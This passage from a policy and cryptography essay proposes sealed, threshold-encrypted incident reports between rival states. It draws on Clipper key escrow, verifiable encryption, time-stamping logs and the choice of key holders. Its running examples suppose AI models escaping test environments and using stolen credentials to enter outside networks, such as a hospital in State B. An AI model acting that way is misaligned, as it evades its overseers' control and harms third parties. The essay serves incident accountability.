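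A user could test strings on their own card at about 38 milliseconds each, so the search would take an average of 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. The receiving chip would accept the resulting string, and the two parties would communicate normally. An investigator who removed the outer layer would find a meaningless serial number and key.

A 42-minute search is too slow for a telephone call, but the delay might not matter for e-mail or stored files. Blaze wrote a file-storage program that ran the search in the background. He also calculated that sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. Two users who both wanted to avoid wiretaps didn't need the search, because the recipient could generate an access field on their own chip and load it back in, so the sender never had to transmit one.

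NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* came out on 2 June 1994, when the paper was still a draft that put the search at 28 minutes. The statement correctly said that Blaze's attack did not help anyone eavesdrop. It added that government researchers had known that users could disable the access feature with enough time and effort, and that anyone who wanted to would more likely buy a different device or encrypt twice. That was a fair point about the attack, but it also conceded that escrow would not catch careful people.

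The planned fix was to count faulty fields. Denning and Smid wrote that production cards could pause or lock up after too many of them. Blaze had considered this and disliked it because an enemy could disable someone's card by sending noise down the line. He preferred a longer checksum. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search on a single card from 42 minutes to about five years, but the 128-bit field had no room for it. He suggested making room by leaving 16 bits of the session key out of the field and having investigators find them by trial and error.

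A state that deposits a sealed report is in the same position as Blaze's user, because it produces the data that may later expose it. With Clipper, nobody could tell whether that data would work until they needed it. Public-key methods allow much better checks that a deposit will open, but they can't show that its contents are true.

### Why the programme died

Clipper was unpopular even before Blaze found a flaw in it. NIST received comments on the proposed standard from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly all of those from outside government were hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so they were not all independent opinions. Many objected that the cipher was secret and that the government had not said who would hold the keys. The government adopted the standard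 anyway. NIST expected it to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

Hardly anyone bought devices with the Clipper chip. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone units by early 1996, including some models without the chip. The government could not force private buyers to use escrow without a new law. Officials accepted that determined criminals would avoid Clipper, but they hoped to catch careless ones.

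In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore offered to work with industry on a replacement for Clipper that could run in software, would not use a secret cipher, and might let private companies hold the keys. Later proposals offered looser export rules for software with escrowed keys. Blaze doubted that a better checksum would have saved the chip. The growing database of keys would have attracted thieves, and the scheme required special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules, which were its main leverage over manufacturers, and had given up on escrow.

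The economic problem wouldn't affect sealed reports, because a system with seven holders and a few depositors doesn't need a chip in every telephone or mass-market adoption.

The National Research Council noted that the two key holders, NIST and the Treasury, both answered to the president, so corruption at the top could reach both. The Treasury also had the authority to conduct some wiretaps, so it might want to use the keys it was guarding. The Council considered giving the keys to the courts instead, but judges might then have to rule on misconduct in their own branch. The double locks protected the keys from thieves and dishonest clerks, but a government that wanted to misuse the system could have ordered both agencies to cooperate. In a scheme between States A and B, NIST and the Treasury would therefore count as a single bloc holding every share.

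### Letting the owner split the key

Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different kind of escrow in 1992, the year before Clipper. In his *fair cryptosystems*, users choose their own private keys and split them among several trustees, who can check their pieces without seeing the whole key.

Micali's scheme uses nearly the same arithmetic as Pedersen's key ceremony, but the user knows the private key from the start, unlike the holders in Pedersen's ceremony, who create a joint key that none of them knows. Once the trustees have checked their pieces against the user's public key, an authority can certify the public key for general use.

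Micali also described versions in which some of the trustees could recover a key without the rest. His approach improved on Clipper because it needed neither a secret cipher nor a government workstation to generate everyone's keys.

NIST's 1994 notice mentions an inventor who claimed that Clipper infringed a patent issued that January. The notice does not name the inventor, but Micali's patent on fair cryptosystems dates from that month.

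In 1995, Joe Kilian and Tom Leighton found that a user who is free to choose the escrowed key can choose it so that its public half also contains a second public key, whose private half the user never gives to anyone. Criminals could then use the second key while holding a valid certificate for the first. Kilian and Leighton proposed that the user and the authorities choose the key together.

This trick wouldn't work with sealed reports, because the holders generate the joint key and depositors only use it. Other designs of the period were closer to the sealed-report scheme. The National Research Council described "data recovery centers" that held no user keys. A program would encrypt each file's key with the centre's public key and store the result alongside the file, and the centre would decrypt it on a valid request. One commercial product could split its master key among up to 255 trustees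 using a threshold scheme. Companies were already selling most of the necessary technology in the mid-1990s, but for use within one organisation or under one legal system.

### Testing the experts' objections

In 1997 a group of cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. When American and British leaders renewed the demand for access to encrypted data, most of the group worked together again on *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), which remains the standard case against what they call exceptional access. They were arguing against a general requirement on phones and messaging services, so each of their arguments needs to be tested separately against a scheme with a few sealed reports and a few key holders.

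If one set of keys opens everything, whoever steals it can read everything. The 1997 group had warned that key holders could also have dishonest employees. Abelson and colleagues gave examples of access systems that attackers had exploited. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the wiretapping features of a Vodafone switch in Greece to listen to about a hundred senior officials, including the prime minister. Chinese agents also broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people American investigators were watching.

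The largest known case became public in October 2024, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telephone companies and might have reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps, which a 1994 law requires. The following month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the intruders had stolen call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered requests. By December American officials were recommending encrypted messaging apps.

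A sealed-report archive would be tiny in comparison, but a foreign intelligence service would want every document in it. Splitting the key helps, but the rivals already hold some of the shares. If *k* is four, B's three holders need to steal only one more share to read everything A has deposited, and A's holders could do the same to B, while an outsider would have to steal four. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the parties in the scheme than to anyone else, and a higher threshold is the obvious defence.

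Abelson and colleagues also objected that escrow conflicts with *forward secrecy*, the practice of deleting keys right after use so that a later theft can't expose old messages. Sealed reports have this weakness by design, because a report that others must be able to open in ten years needs a key that still works then. The holders can limit the damage from a theft by creating a new joint key from time to time and destroying their shares of each old key once nobody needs the reports sealed with it.

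**Complexity.** The 1997 group found serious flaws in every key-escrow design then public. In 2015 the experts expected that hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test access features, and that testing would be harder because police would mostly use the features in secret. They noted that the NSA had examined telephone switches with built-in wiretapping and found security problems in every switch submitted.

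This objection is the easiest to answer for sealed reports. Everyone could inspect the single protocol, which perhaps three programs would implement, whereas Clipper's users could not even see the cipher. The holders could also rehearse openly with dummy reports several times a year. However, threshold decryption is far more intricate than an XOR of two numbers, and the previous section described election systems whose designers got the key ceremony wrong. If a real decryption happens only once a decade, the holders will also get little practice under pressure.

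A smaller technical objection concerns forgery. Modern encryption often uses the same key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so a third party who obtains this key can forge messages as well as read them, as Abelson and colleagues noted. After an opening, the holders would have the report key and could encrypt a false version of the report with it. But if the deposit includes a fingerprint of the original encrypted text, and all seven holders keep a copy of it, the false version would not match the fingerprint.

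Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to key escrow. They asked whether messages between the US and China would need keys in escrow with both governments, whether any single agent could be acceptable to both, and whether one government could obtain access without the other's agreement. Ten years ago, they meant these questions rhetorically, to show that the idea was hopeless.

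In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, reportedly including those of users in other countries. In February Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. American officials objected to the order, and in August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the press reported a new order limited to British users. The European Commission published its own plan for lawful access to data, which covers encryption, in June 2025.

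The agreement on sealed reports is entirely about who may open what. A threshold answers part of the experts' question in a way that a single escrow agent could not, because with *k* at five, neither state's bloc can open a report with only N's help. The agreement would also bind only a few institutions that had chosen to join, not every company that sells telephones. But a government could still order a holder on its territory to hand over its share and forbid it to tell anyone, much as Britain did with Apple. The government of the country where N is located could do the same to N.

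Security engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several people. Abelson and colleagues argued that police could not accept these precautions because they want data quickly. Clipper supports their argument, since its designers planned to take the components out of the safes to meet the two-hour goal.

Access to sealed reports can be much slower. The open warning covers the first hours, and the rest can usually wait a few days while officials fetch their key shares. The exception is a crisis in which one state is about to treat an accident as an attack. Even then, the quickest way to read the report is to ask the depositor, who can keep a copy of the report key and release it within minutes. Anyone with a copy of the deposit can check that the key opens it. The others have to wait for the officials' shares only if the depositor refuses or can't answer, which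 is also when they will be most nervous.

The biggest difference from Clipper is the depositor's role. A state writes its own report and knows who holds the key shares, whereas a telephone user had no say in what the access field contained and wasn't told when investigators obtained the key. This removes much of the civil-liberties objection, at least when the depositor is a state or a large company and the report doesn't expose its customers' private data. As with Clipper, though, those with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

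Because the holders are rivals, nobody can order both A's and B's holders to cooperate with a valid request. Clipper didn't have this problem, since the attorney general could expect NIST and the Treasury to cooperate.

### Escrowed identities for AI agents in China

Key escrow now extends to AI. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that links AI agents to the people or companies behind them while hiding those identities from the businesses the agents deal with. The authors come from the organisations that built and run the system, and the first author's company has a stake in the operator. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, so the paper contains no results from use.

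The system splits knowledge between two institutions instead of splitting a key. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity, issues a reference number, and knows whose number it is. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to that number. Neither has the information to link a person to an agent on its own. Only a legal authority can make that link, by first compelling the State Information Center to give up the agent's number and then compelling the ministry to match the number to a name.

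He and colleagues respond to the two expert reports. They argue that the split answers the objection about concentrated targets, because a thief who breaks into one agency gets only half of what is needed. They say it partly answers the objection about complexity, because it uses separate institutions instead of new cryptography. They concede that it does not address the danger of a precedent for state access.

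The first answer holds against ordinary thieves, but Clipper had the same defence and the same gap. Both agencies belong to one state, and the authors acknowledge that no technical control would stop that state from improperly compelling both of them. They also admit that nobody can audit a trace from beginning to end. Each agency can log its own step, but an inspector who could connect the two logs would have both halves of the secret. The system does not notify the person traced.

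The paper acknowledges that a cryptographic threshold would resist abuse better, but gives two reasons for not using one. A threshold would have required rebuilding the national identity service, and the state would in practice have appointed all the members of the quorum, so their independence would still have depended on institutions rather than mathematics.

The second reason is a good one within a single country but much weaker between rivals. Neither A nor B appoints all seven holders, and B's officials have a strong incentive to refuse an improper request from A's officials.

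However, the Chinese system would not have solved Hugging Face's problem in July. Registration is voluntary, and an agent proves its link to a registered owner only when a service requests proof. Models that escape from a test and use stolen credentials have no reason to present their own.

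## What goes into a sealed report and how others can check it

A depositor could submit nonsense, as a Clipper user could by exploiting Blaze's finding. The depositor could encrypt random characters, label the file "serious incident" and take credit for being open, and seven holders would guard the file for years.

The holders will therefore want to check reports that they can't read. They may want to know whether they could open a report, whether it has the required fields, whether anyone has changed it since it was deposited, and whether it is true. Cryptographers have good ways to check the first three, but not whether the report is true.

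### Making a deposit

Suppose the company in State A whose model entered a network in State B is ready to write its report. State A's government has already sent State B the open warning.

1. The company fills in a form with fixed fields and attaches the logs.
2. It encrypts everything with a random report key, and encrypts that key with the seven holders' joint public key.
3. It writes the header and includes it in the proof that protects the sealed key.
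4. It signs the whole deposit. Nobody else can then file in its name, and it can't later deny having written the report.
5. It sends a hash of the deposit (its digital fingerprint) to a public log. The log's operator adds the date and returns a receipt.
6. It sends the deposit, the receipt and several proofs to the holders, who check them and store their copies.

Existing rules suggest some of the fields for a sealed report. California's law, in the copy on the legal database CounselStack, lists four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU's code of practice requires a report to cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government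 Notifications* (2025). Neither list includes the full abilities of an unreleased model or its written reasoning. A sealed form could include both, because nobody reads it on arrival.

The company should file before it fully understands the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the European Commission's view that early signs of an incident are scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a provider notices. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests that severe incidents may call for a quick first report that its author can amend later. The EU code takes this approach, requiring a first report after two to fifteen days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within sixty days of the incident's resolution. Under seal, each update would be a new deposit and earlier deposits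 would stay in place, so a later reader could see what the author changed.

### Proving that the holders can open it

A sealed pair like the one in the ElGamal example always decrypts to some number. Shoup and Gennaro's proof protects the pair against tampering, but it doesn't show that the number is the key to the report. The depositor needs **verifiable encryption** to show that.

Verifiable encryption, as Takahashi and Zaverucha define it in *Verifiable Encryption from MPC-in-the-Head*, lets a sender convince a checker who has no decryption key that the encrypted data has a stated property. The checker learns nothing else about the data. If the check succeeds, whoever has the key will get data with that property, even if the sender tried to cheat.

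The property here could be that the sealed key is the one that encrypted the report. One way to make that testable is to start every report with the same sixteen characters, such as SEALED REPORT V1. The standard cipher AES works on blocks of sixteen characters, so everyone knows the first block and can see its encrypted form. The depositor has to prove that the sealed key encrypts the known block into that form.

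A simple version of Takahashi and Zaverucha's method splits the key into three parts. If the report key is 30, as in the earlier example, the parts might be 41, 77 and 15. They add up to 133, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 103.

1. The depositor encrypts each part separately with the joint public key.
2. It imagines three clerks who each know one part. By exchanging messages, the clerks could work out the encrypted first block without any of them learning the whole key. The depositor plays all three roles and commits to a transcript for each clerk.
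3. A random challenge picks two clerks, say those with 41 and 77. The depositor reveals their parts, their transcripts and the random numbers it used to encrypt the parts.
4. Anyone can now encrypt 41 and 77 again to see whether the results match, and check that the two clerks followed the rules. The 15 stays sealed, so the key could still be any number.
5. To open the report, the holders decrypt the 15 and add the three parts together.

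If the depositor cheats, at least one pair of clerks won't match up, and the challenge picks such a pair at least one time in three. A cheat could still pass a single round up to two times in three, so the depositor repeats the exercise with new parts. After 219 rounds, a cheat has less than one chance in 2¹²⁸ of passing every time.

There are more efficient versions, such as Takahashi and Zaverucha's, which is meant to work with many kinds of encryption, including threshold decryption. They used it to seal an AES key with Kyber, a quantum-resistant method, and the 22-kilobyte proof took 68 milliseconds to make and as long to check. Camenisch and Damgård had already extended an earlier method to thresholds in *Verifiable Encryption and Applications to Group Signatures and Signature Sharing* (1998). But Takahashi and Zaverucha found that the basic construction in that paper can fail with encryption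 that very occasionally decrypts wrongly, as most lattice-based quantum-resistant methods do. A cheat could get the checker to accept a deposit that decrypts to random data. They also describe a way to fix this.

This proves only that the key correctly decrypts the first sixteen characters, so the rest of the file could still be noise. *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025) deals with a similar problem in selling data, where the buyer wants to know before paying that a long encrypted file contains what was promised. The seller publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them, and proves that the encrypted file matches it. A depositor could do the same for the whole report.

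### Proving that the fields are there

A depositor could make a valid commitment to random data, so it also has to show that the committed text is a completed form. It can do this with a **zero-knowledge proof**, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In *Coral*, Angel, Celi and colleagues (2025) built a system that proves that a committed file follows a given grammar, the formal rules for what may appear where. Checking an analysis is much easier than doing one, so an ordinary program first breaks the file into a tree, with the form at the top, then the fields, then the values. The proof shows only that every branch obeys the rules and matches the hidden text. On an ordinary laptop, the system produced proofs of under 20 kilobytes in seconds, and checking one took less than 70 milliseconds.

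Their system handles simple data formats such as JSON, which would suit a form, but not PDF files or web pages. The depositor would therefore attach those by fingerprint, without a proof of their format.

Once the depositor has proved the form's structure, it can prove facts about single fields. It could show that the severity in the header matches the severity in the sealed form, which would stop it from listing a fault as minor in the header when the sealed form reports a disaster.

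A complete form can still be useless. The proof can establish that the date field contains a date and that the root-cause field has at least 500 characters, but a depositor could fill the root-cause field with irrelevant text.

### Fixing the text and the date

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explained how to date a document. To prove that it existed before a certain moment, its author must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. To prove that it was created after a certain moment, the author must include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's share prices. The first proof is the useful one for sealed reports, because someone who wrote a false account in advance could add the share prices on the day.

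Publishing a document's hash can show that the document existed by that date. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a chain of hashes in which each new entry depends on the one before, so that nobody can change an old entry without changing all the later ones. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used their ideas since 1995. Surety prints a weekly summary hash in *The New York Times*, according to its *Our Technology*, so a forger would also have to replace the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

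The modern equivalent is an append-only log. The operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. In June, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out an internet standard for such logs in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. The standard is meant for software suppliers, but most of it would suit sealed reports. The author signs a statement, the operator checks the signature and registers the statement, and the author gets a receipt that anyone can verify offline. If the contents are too sensitive to send, the author can register a hash of them instead.

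The receipt is short because the operator combines the hashes in pairs and keeps pairing the results until a single hash covers the whole log. In the IETF standard's example, proving that one entry is in a log of eight requires three other hashes. For a log of a million entries, the proof would require about twenty.

An operator might show A one version of the log and B another. To guard against this, A, B and N could each run a log and require a receipt from all three logs. They could also compare summary hashes every day, which would take a clerk a few minutes.

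The company should hash the encrypted deposit rather than the plain text, because a rival could guess the contents of a short form and test each guess against a hash of the plain text. It should also include a fingerprint of the report key. With some common ciphers, a person who chooses two keys can build one encrypted file that opens to a different text with each key. Without the fingerprint, a depositor could seal one key for the holders and, in a crisis, hand out the other, which would open the file to a more flattering report.

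A time-stamp can stay valid after the method used to make it is broken. According to a description kept by DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University, one can do this by stamping the document and its old certificate together in a new system before the old one breaks. Anyone who later learned to forge A's signature still couldn't add the forgery to last year's log.

### Whether the report is true

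Proofs of this kind cannot show that a report is true, though some measures can make lying harder. A report that can be opened and is complete, signed and dated may still be false. The IETF standard acknowledges that authors can register false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and can choose which statements to register.

**Logs signed by hardware.** *SCITT Architecture* (Birkholz, 2025) quotes a definition of attestation in which hardware stores and signs a set of measurements, and someone else checks the signature. Chips in a data centre could sign records of which programs ran and when each machine connected to the outside, and the company would attach those records to its report. *Emission Impossible* (2025) applies a related idea to carbon emissions. A data centre uses signed power readings to prove a claim about them, and the person checking sees only three numbers.

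The signatures have to date from the incident, because a company that signs its logs afterwards can edit them first. B would also have to trust the chips, which A might have made. Even perfect logs can show that a model connected to B's network at 02:14 but not whether anyone intended it to, which is the most important fact.

**Evidence held by the victim.** Hugging Face had its own log of the July attack before it knew whose model was responsible. If a report's author knows that the victim has such a log but not what is in it, the author risks being contradicted on any invented detail. Separate sources can also add to one another. In an aviation example from Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US database of wildlife collisions and added information to another 7% that others had also reported. B could seal its own log on the day of the attack, before anyone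 opens A's report, so that neither side could adjust its account to fit the other's.

This works only if the incident left traces outside the company. If the model never got out of the company's network, the company has all the evidence.

**Penalties.** California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). An analysis prepared for the California Legislature records two changes that weakened the bill: an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which the law's main duties begin. No one can fine State A. A state caught making a false deposit would mostly lose credibility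 for future deposits, which may matter a good deal to a government that expects more incidents.

### Three headers for one incident

The holders will want a detailed header because they will use it to decide whether to open a report, but the depositor will want less detail. The table shows three possible headers for the example incident.

| Header | What B learns |
|---|---|
| Incident report, deposited 12 May | Something happened in A that its author thought worth sealing. B can look for other signs from the same days, such as a postponed product or a rush of software patches. |
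| Incident report, deposited 12 May. A model left its test environment on 9 May. | Somebody in A has a model that can escape from a test, and the controls on it failed. B can search its own logs for those three days. |
| Incident report, deposited 12 May. A model left its test environment on 9 May and entered a hospital network in State B. Severity 4 of 5. | B knows where to search and will probably find the intrusion on its own. It also learns how serious A thinks the incident was. Anyone else who sees the header learns that the hospital's network is weak. |

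The signature also identifies the author, so A's government could sign for all its companies to conceal which of them had the incident. A header might include an expiry date. *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Camenisch and Shoup, 2003) suggested this for escrowed keys. Honest holders would refuse to open the report after that date, but holders would still be able to open it.

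Even the shortest header reveals that a deposit exists. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026), a study of public letters whose signatures stay private until enough people have signed, distinguishes two kinds of privacy. *Failure privacy* conceals the signers' names if too few people sign, while *attempt privacy* also conceals that anyone tried. A sealed report that nobody ever opens has failure privacy, but it lacks attempt privacy if its dated header appears in a public log.

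A regular schedule could restore it. Every company in the scheme would deposit a file of the same size each Monday, and most files would contain only the statement "nothing to report". The format proof would show that a file contains either a completed form or that statement, without showing which. A company that wanted to hide an incident would also have to sign a false statement every week. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California already requires regular filing from large developers, who must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

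The schedule has two drawbacks, though. An incident on a Tuesday would not be dated until six days later, and the holders would have hundreds of reports with identical headers and no way to tell which one to open.

The best header probably depends on what the author has already disclosed. In the example, A has warned B about the intrusion, so B would learn little from even the longest header, though the public copy should leave out the hospital. If the model never left the company's network and nobody outside knows about the incident, the weekly schedule protects the company much better. The company could add a more detailed header later if the incident became public.

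### Splitting the report into layers

Someone who needs to know whose model broke in doesn't need a map of the company's network. The depositor can therefore divide the report into layers and encrypt each with its own key:

- whose models were involved and what they were after
- the flaws and credentials they used
- the step-by-step log of their actions
- the unreleased model's abilities, its written reasoning, and the network layout

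The holders could open the top layer and leave the rest sealed. The depositor could itself release the key to the flaws once everyone had patched them. A single hash in the log would cover all four layers, so nobody could later attach a new bottom layer to an old top one.

With one joint key, any *k* holders can open every layer, and only the rules limit them to the top one. To require four holders for the top layer and six for the bottom, the parties need two joint keys and two key ceremonies, and each holder has to keep two shares.

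Depositors will also be tempted to hide embarrassing facts in the bottom layer, so the form should assign each field to a layer in advance. In California, officials make similar choices after a report is filed. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't request companies' incident reports, and that even the versions for lawmakers may be redacted.

A cooperating depositor can reveal a single field without opening any layer. *zkTax* (2023) describes a prototype for American tax returns. A taxpayer starts from a signed digital copy of the form, chooses which lines to show, and produces a proof that those lines come from the signed original. A's company could similarly prove that its sealed report contains "no" under "patient data copied". B would know that the company had written this on 12 May, before anyone had accused it. The method doesn't help once the depositor refuses to cooperate,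 because only someone who knows the contents can make the proof.

### Reasons to file honestly

People may have little reason to put the truth in a report that rivals could one day read. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching people about accidents and punishing those responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reporting. The most admired system for learning covers American aviation safety. It is run by NASA, not the agency that regulates the airlines. The staff remove names, and the regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but an American railway system on the same model attracted 23 of about 800 companies.

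Sealed reports are closer to the railway case. If a competitor receives a report about the only model of its kind, removing the name won't hide who it came from. A rival state can promise not to punish the author, but it will still know what the report says.

The reply is that an honest report also insures its author against a later accusation, provided that it fits B's evidence. Suppose being believed is worth *b* to A, and the secrets that B reads are worth *s*. If A lies instead, it keeps its secrets and still gains *b*, unless the evidence exposes the lie. That happens with probability *q* and costs A a further penalty *L*. Honesty is then the better choice if

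*b* − *s* > (1 − *q*)*b* − *qL*, which simplifies to *q*(*b* + *L*) > *s*

If *b* is 30, *L* is 20 and *s* is 10, A should be honest when *q*, the chance of exposure, is above 20%. If layers reduce *s*, the secrets at risk, to 4, the threshold falls to 8%. Signed hardware logs and the victim's evidence raise *q*. The chance that anyone ever opens the report doesn't affect the threshold, because all of these gains and losses occur only if it is opened.

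That last result is too favorable to the scheme. If B steals the report or opens it secretly, A loses its secrets and gets no credit for honesty, so any doubt A has about security gives it a reason to lie. The calculation also assumes that the incident was an accident rather than a deliberate attack.

A dated record also shows what the author knew and when. This helps a company that warned the victim the day it found the problem, but an honest first deposit is evidence against a company that waited four days. According to act legal, the European Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company's lawyers will want to know whether courts in a rival country agree. Until they know, they will probably advise leaving things out, which is harder to detect than a lie.

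## Who holds the key shares and how many must agree

Key holders can fail a depositor by opening a report that should have stayed sealed, or fail a victim by being unreachable or unwilling to open one when a crisis requires it. The choice of institutions and of *k*, the number of holders who must agree, affects both risks, and most changes that reduce one increase the other.

### Candidates

States A and B each choose three of the seven key holders, so they will argue mostly about the seventh, the neutral holder N. The table compares the obvious candidates for N.

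| Candidate | Whom it answers to | Who could compel it | Can it act at night? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, regulator or national laboratory | Its government | Its government | A ministry with a duty officer can |
| AI safety institute | Usually a ministry | The same government | Only with a new duty roster |
| International organisation | Its member states, probably including A and B | Its host usually can't, by treaty; large contributors can press it | Some can |
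| Court | The law that created it | Nobody directly, if it is independent, though a legislature can change the law | Yes, with a duty judge |
| Company | Its owners | Any state where it has staff or servers | Yes, engineers on call are routine |
| Neutral state | Its own government | Nobody formally; allies and trading partners can press it | Yes, with a crisis desk |

Unlike most other candidates, AI safety institutes have staff who would understand a report. But Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of a government department, so its share would belong to Britain's bloc, just as the shares of A's ministry, regulator and laboratory belong to A's. A state still gains from using three holders, because a fire or theft in one building would not affect the other two shares.

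Judges are usually slow because they want to hear both sides, but they can act quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand in Arizona, and the court issued an order within about a day. Arizona executed him anyway. A court with a key share would not need anyone to obey it for its partial decryption to work.

N's neutrality depends on both rivals believing in it. Switzerland looks like a natural choice because it has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. But after it adopted European sanctions against Russia in 2022, Russia refused to let it represent Ukraine in Moscow, saying it was no longer neutral. Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments, is a worse case. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company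 in 1970 and rigged many of the machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

An international organisation is probably the best single choice of key holder. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, already runs an emergency centre in Vienna that governments can reach at any hour, and treaties protect its offices and files from Austrian courts. Several neutral holders from different parts of the world would be better still.

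### The cryptologists' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main society of the researchers who invent such schemes, held an online vote for three directors and four officers in autumn 2025. Voting closed on 16 November after a month, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The association used Helios, an open-source voting system, and appointed three trustees, who all had to take part in decrypting the result. Two did, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so nobody could ever read the tally.

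The association voided the election and started a new one on 21 November, with a threshold of two out of three trustees and written instructions for them. Yung resigned as trustee. heise online's *WTF* observed that the cryptologists had apparently worried far more about collusion than about locking themselves out.

They could have had both warnings in advance. In 2024 Benaloh and colleagues had pointed out that losing any one key in this type of election makes the tally impossible to decrypt. They described a simple remedy in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, and any two trustees together have all three.

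A reader of Schneier's (2025) *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* asked whether the new threshold gave up the original purpose of stopping two trustees from colluding. It does, but the association accepted that risk to have a much better chance of getting a result.

A lost key can be easy to recover from in an election, because the voters can vote again. If the holders lose the key to a sealed incident report, only the author can replace the report, and the author may refuse.

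### Reachable holders and stolen shares

Suppose each trustee is independently available with probability 0.9. All three would be available with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. With a threshold of two, the group can also decrypt a report when exactly one trustee is missing. That can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, which adds 24.3% and brings the total to 97.2%.

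The same method gives the risk of theft. Suppose a spy steals each share with probability 0.05 over the life of the key. Both probabilities are invented to illustrate how the choices compare.

| Threshold | Enough holders reachable | Enough shares stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 0.0006% |
| 6 of 7 | 85.0% | 0.00001% |

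The general formula for *k* of *n* holders adds up the probability of every outcome with at least *k* successes:

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*

Here *p* is the probability for one holder, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* holders out of *n*.

When the cryptologists switched from requiring all three key holders to requiring any two, they made theft about 58 times as likely. Requiring five of seven is as dependable as requiring two of three and makes theft about 1,200 times less likely. On these figures, a group with a choice should have more holders and set the threshold somewhat above half.

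### When holders act in blocs

The table assumes that each holder is unreachable, or loses its share, independently of the others. That may be roughly right for three professors who are away on holiday. But in the example of States A and B, A's government can make three holders unavailable at once with one telephone call, and if B's three holders all bought the same software, one flaw in it can expose all three shares.

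If each bloc acts as a single holder, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the seven-holder scheme becomes two-of-three when *k* is four, because any two of A, B and N can open a report. It works 97.2% of the time, and the chance of theft is 0.7% instead of 0.02%. When *k* is five, A and B must both agree, and N makes no difference. The scheme then works 81% of the time instead of 97.4%, and the chance of theft is 0.25%, about 400 times the figure in the table.

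A blocking group is any *n* − *k* + 1 holders, because the remaining *k* − 1 can't open anything without them. For seven holders this gives the following:

| *k* | Smallest blocking group | Can A's bloc block alone? | What B's bloc needs to open a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | No | Nobody else |
| 4 | 4 | No | N, or one of A's holders |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | At least one of A's holders |
| 6 | 2 | Yes, and so can any two holders | At least two of A's holders |
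| 7 | 1 | Yes, and so can any single holder | Everyone |

The difference between four and five is therefore political, because it decides whether each state has a veto.

The most important case is a report by A that B wants to read and A wants to keep closed. A's three holders will not take part, so B needs all three of its own holders and N. The chance of reaching all four is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, compared with 99.7% for reaching at least four of the seven.

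B could also steal the shares it lacks. When *k* is four, B needs one more share, and the chance of stealing at least one of the other four is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. When *k* is five, B needs two more, and the chance falls to 1.4%. A will consider these figures when deciding how much to put in its reports.

### Why the rivals can't have everything

A and B each want to prevent openings they oppose, and each wants to be able to open the other's reports when the other refuses. No symmetric rule can satisfy all four wishes.

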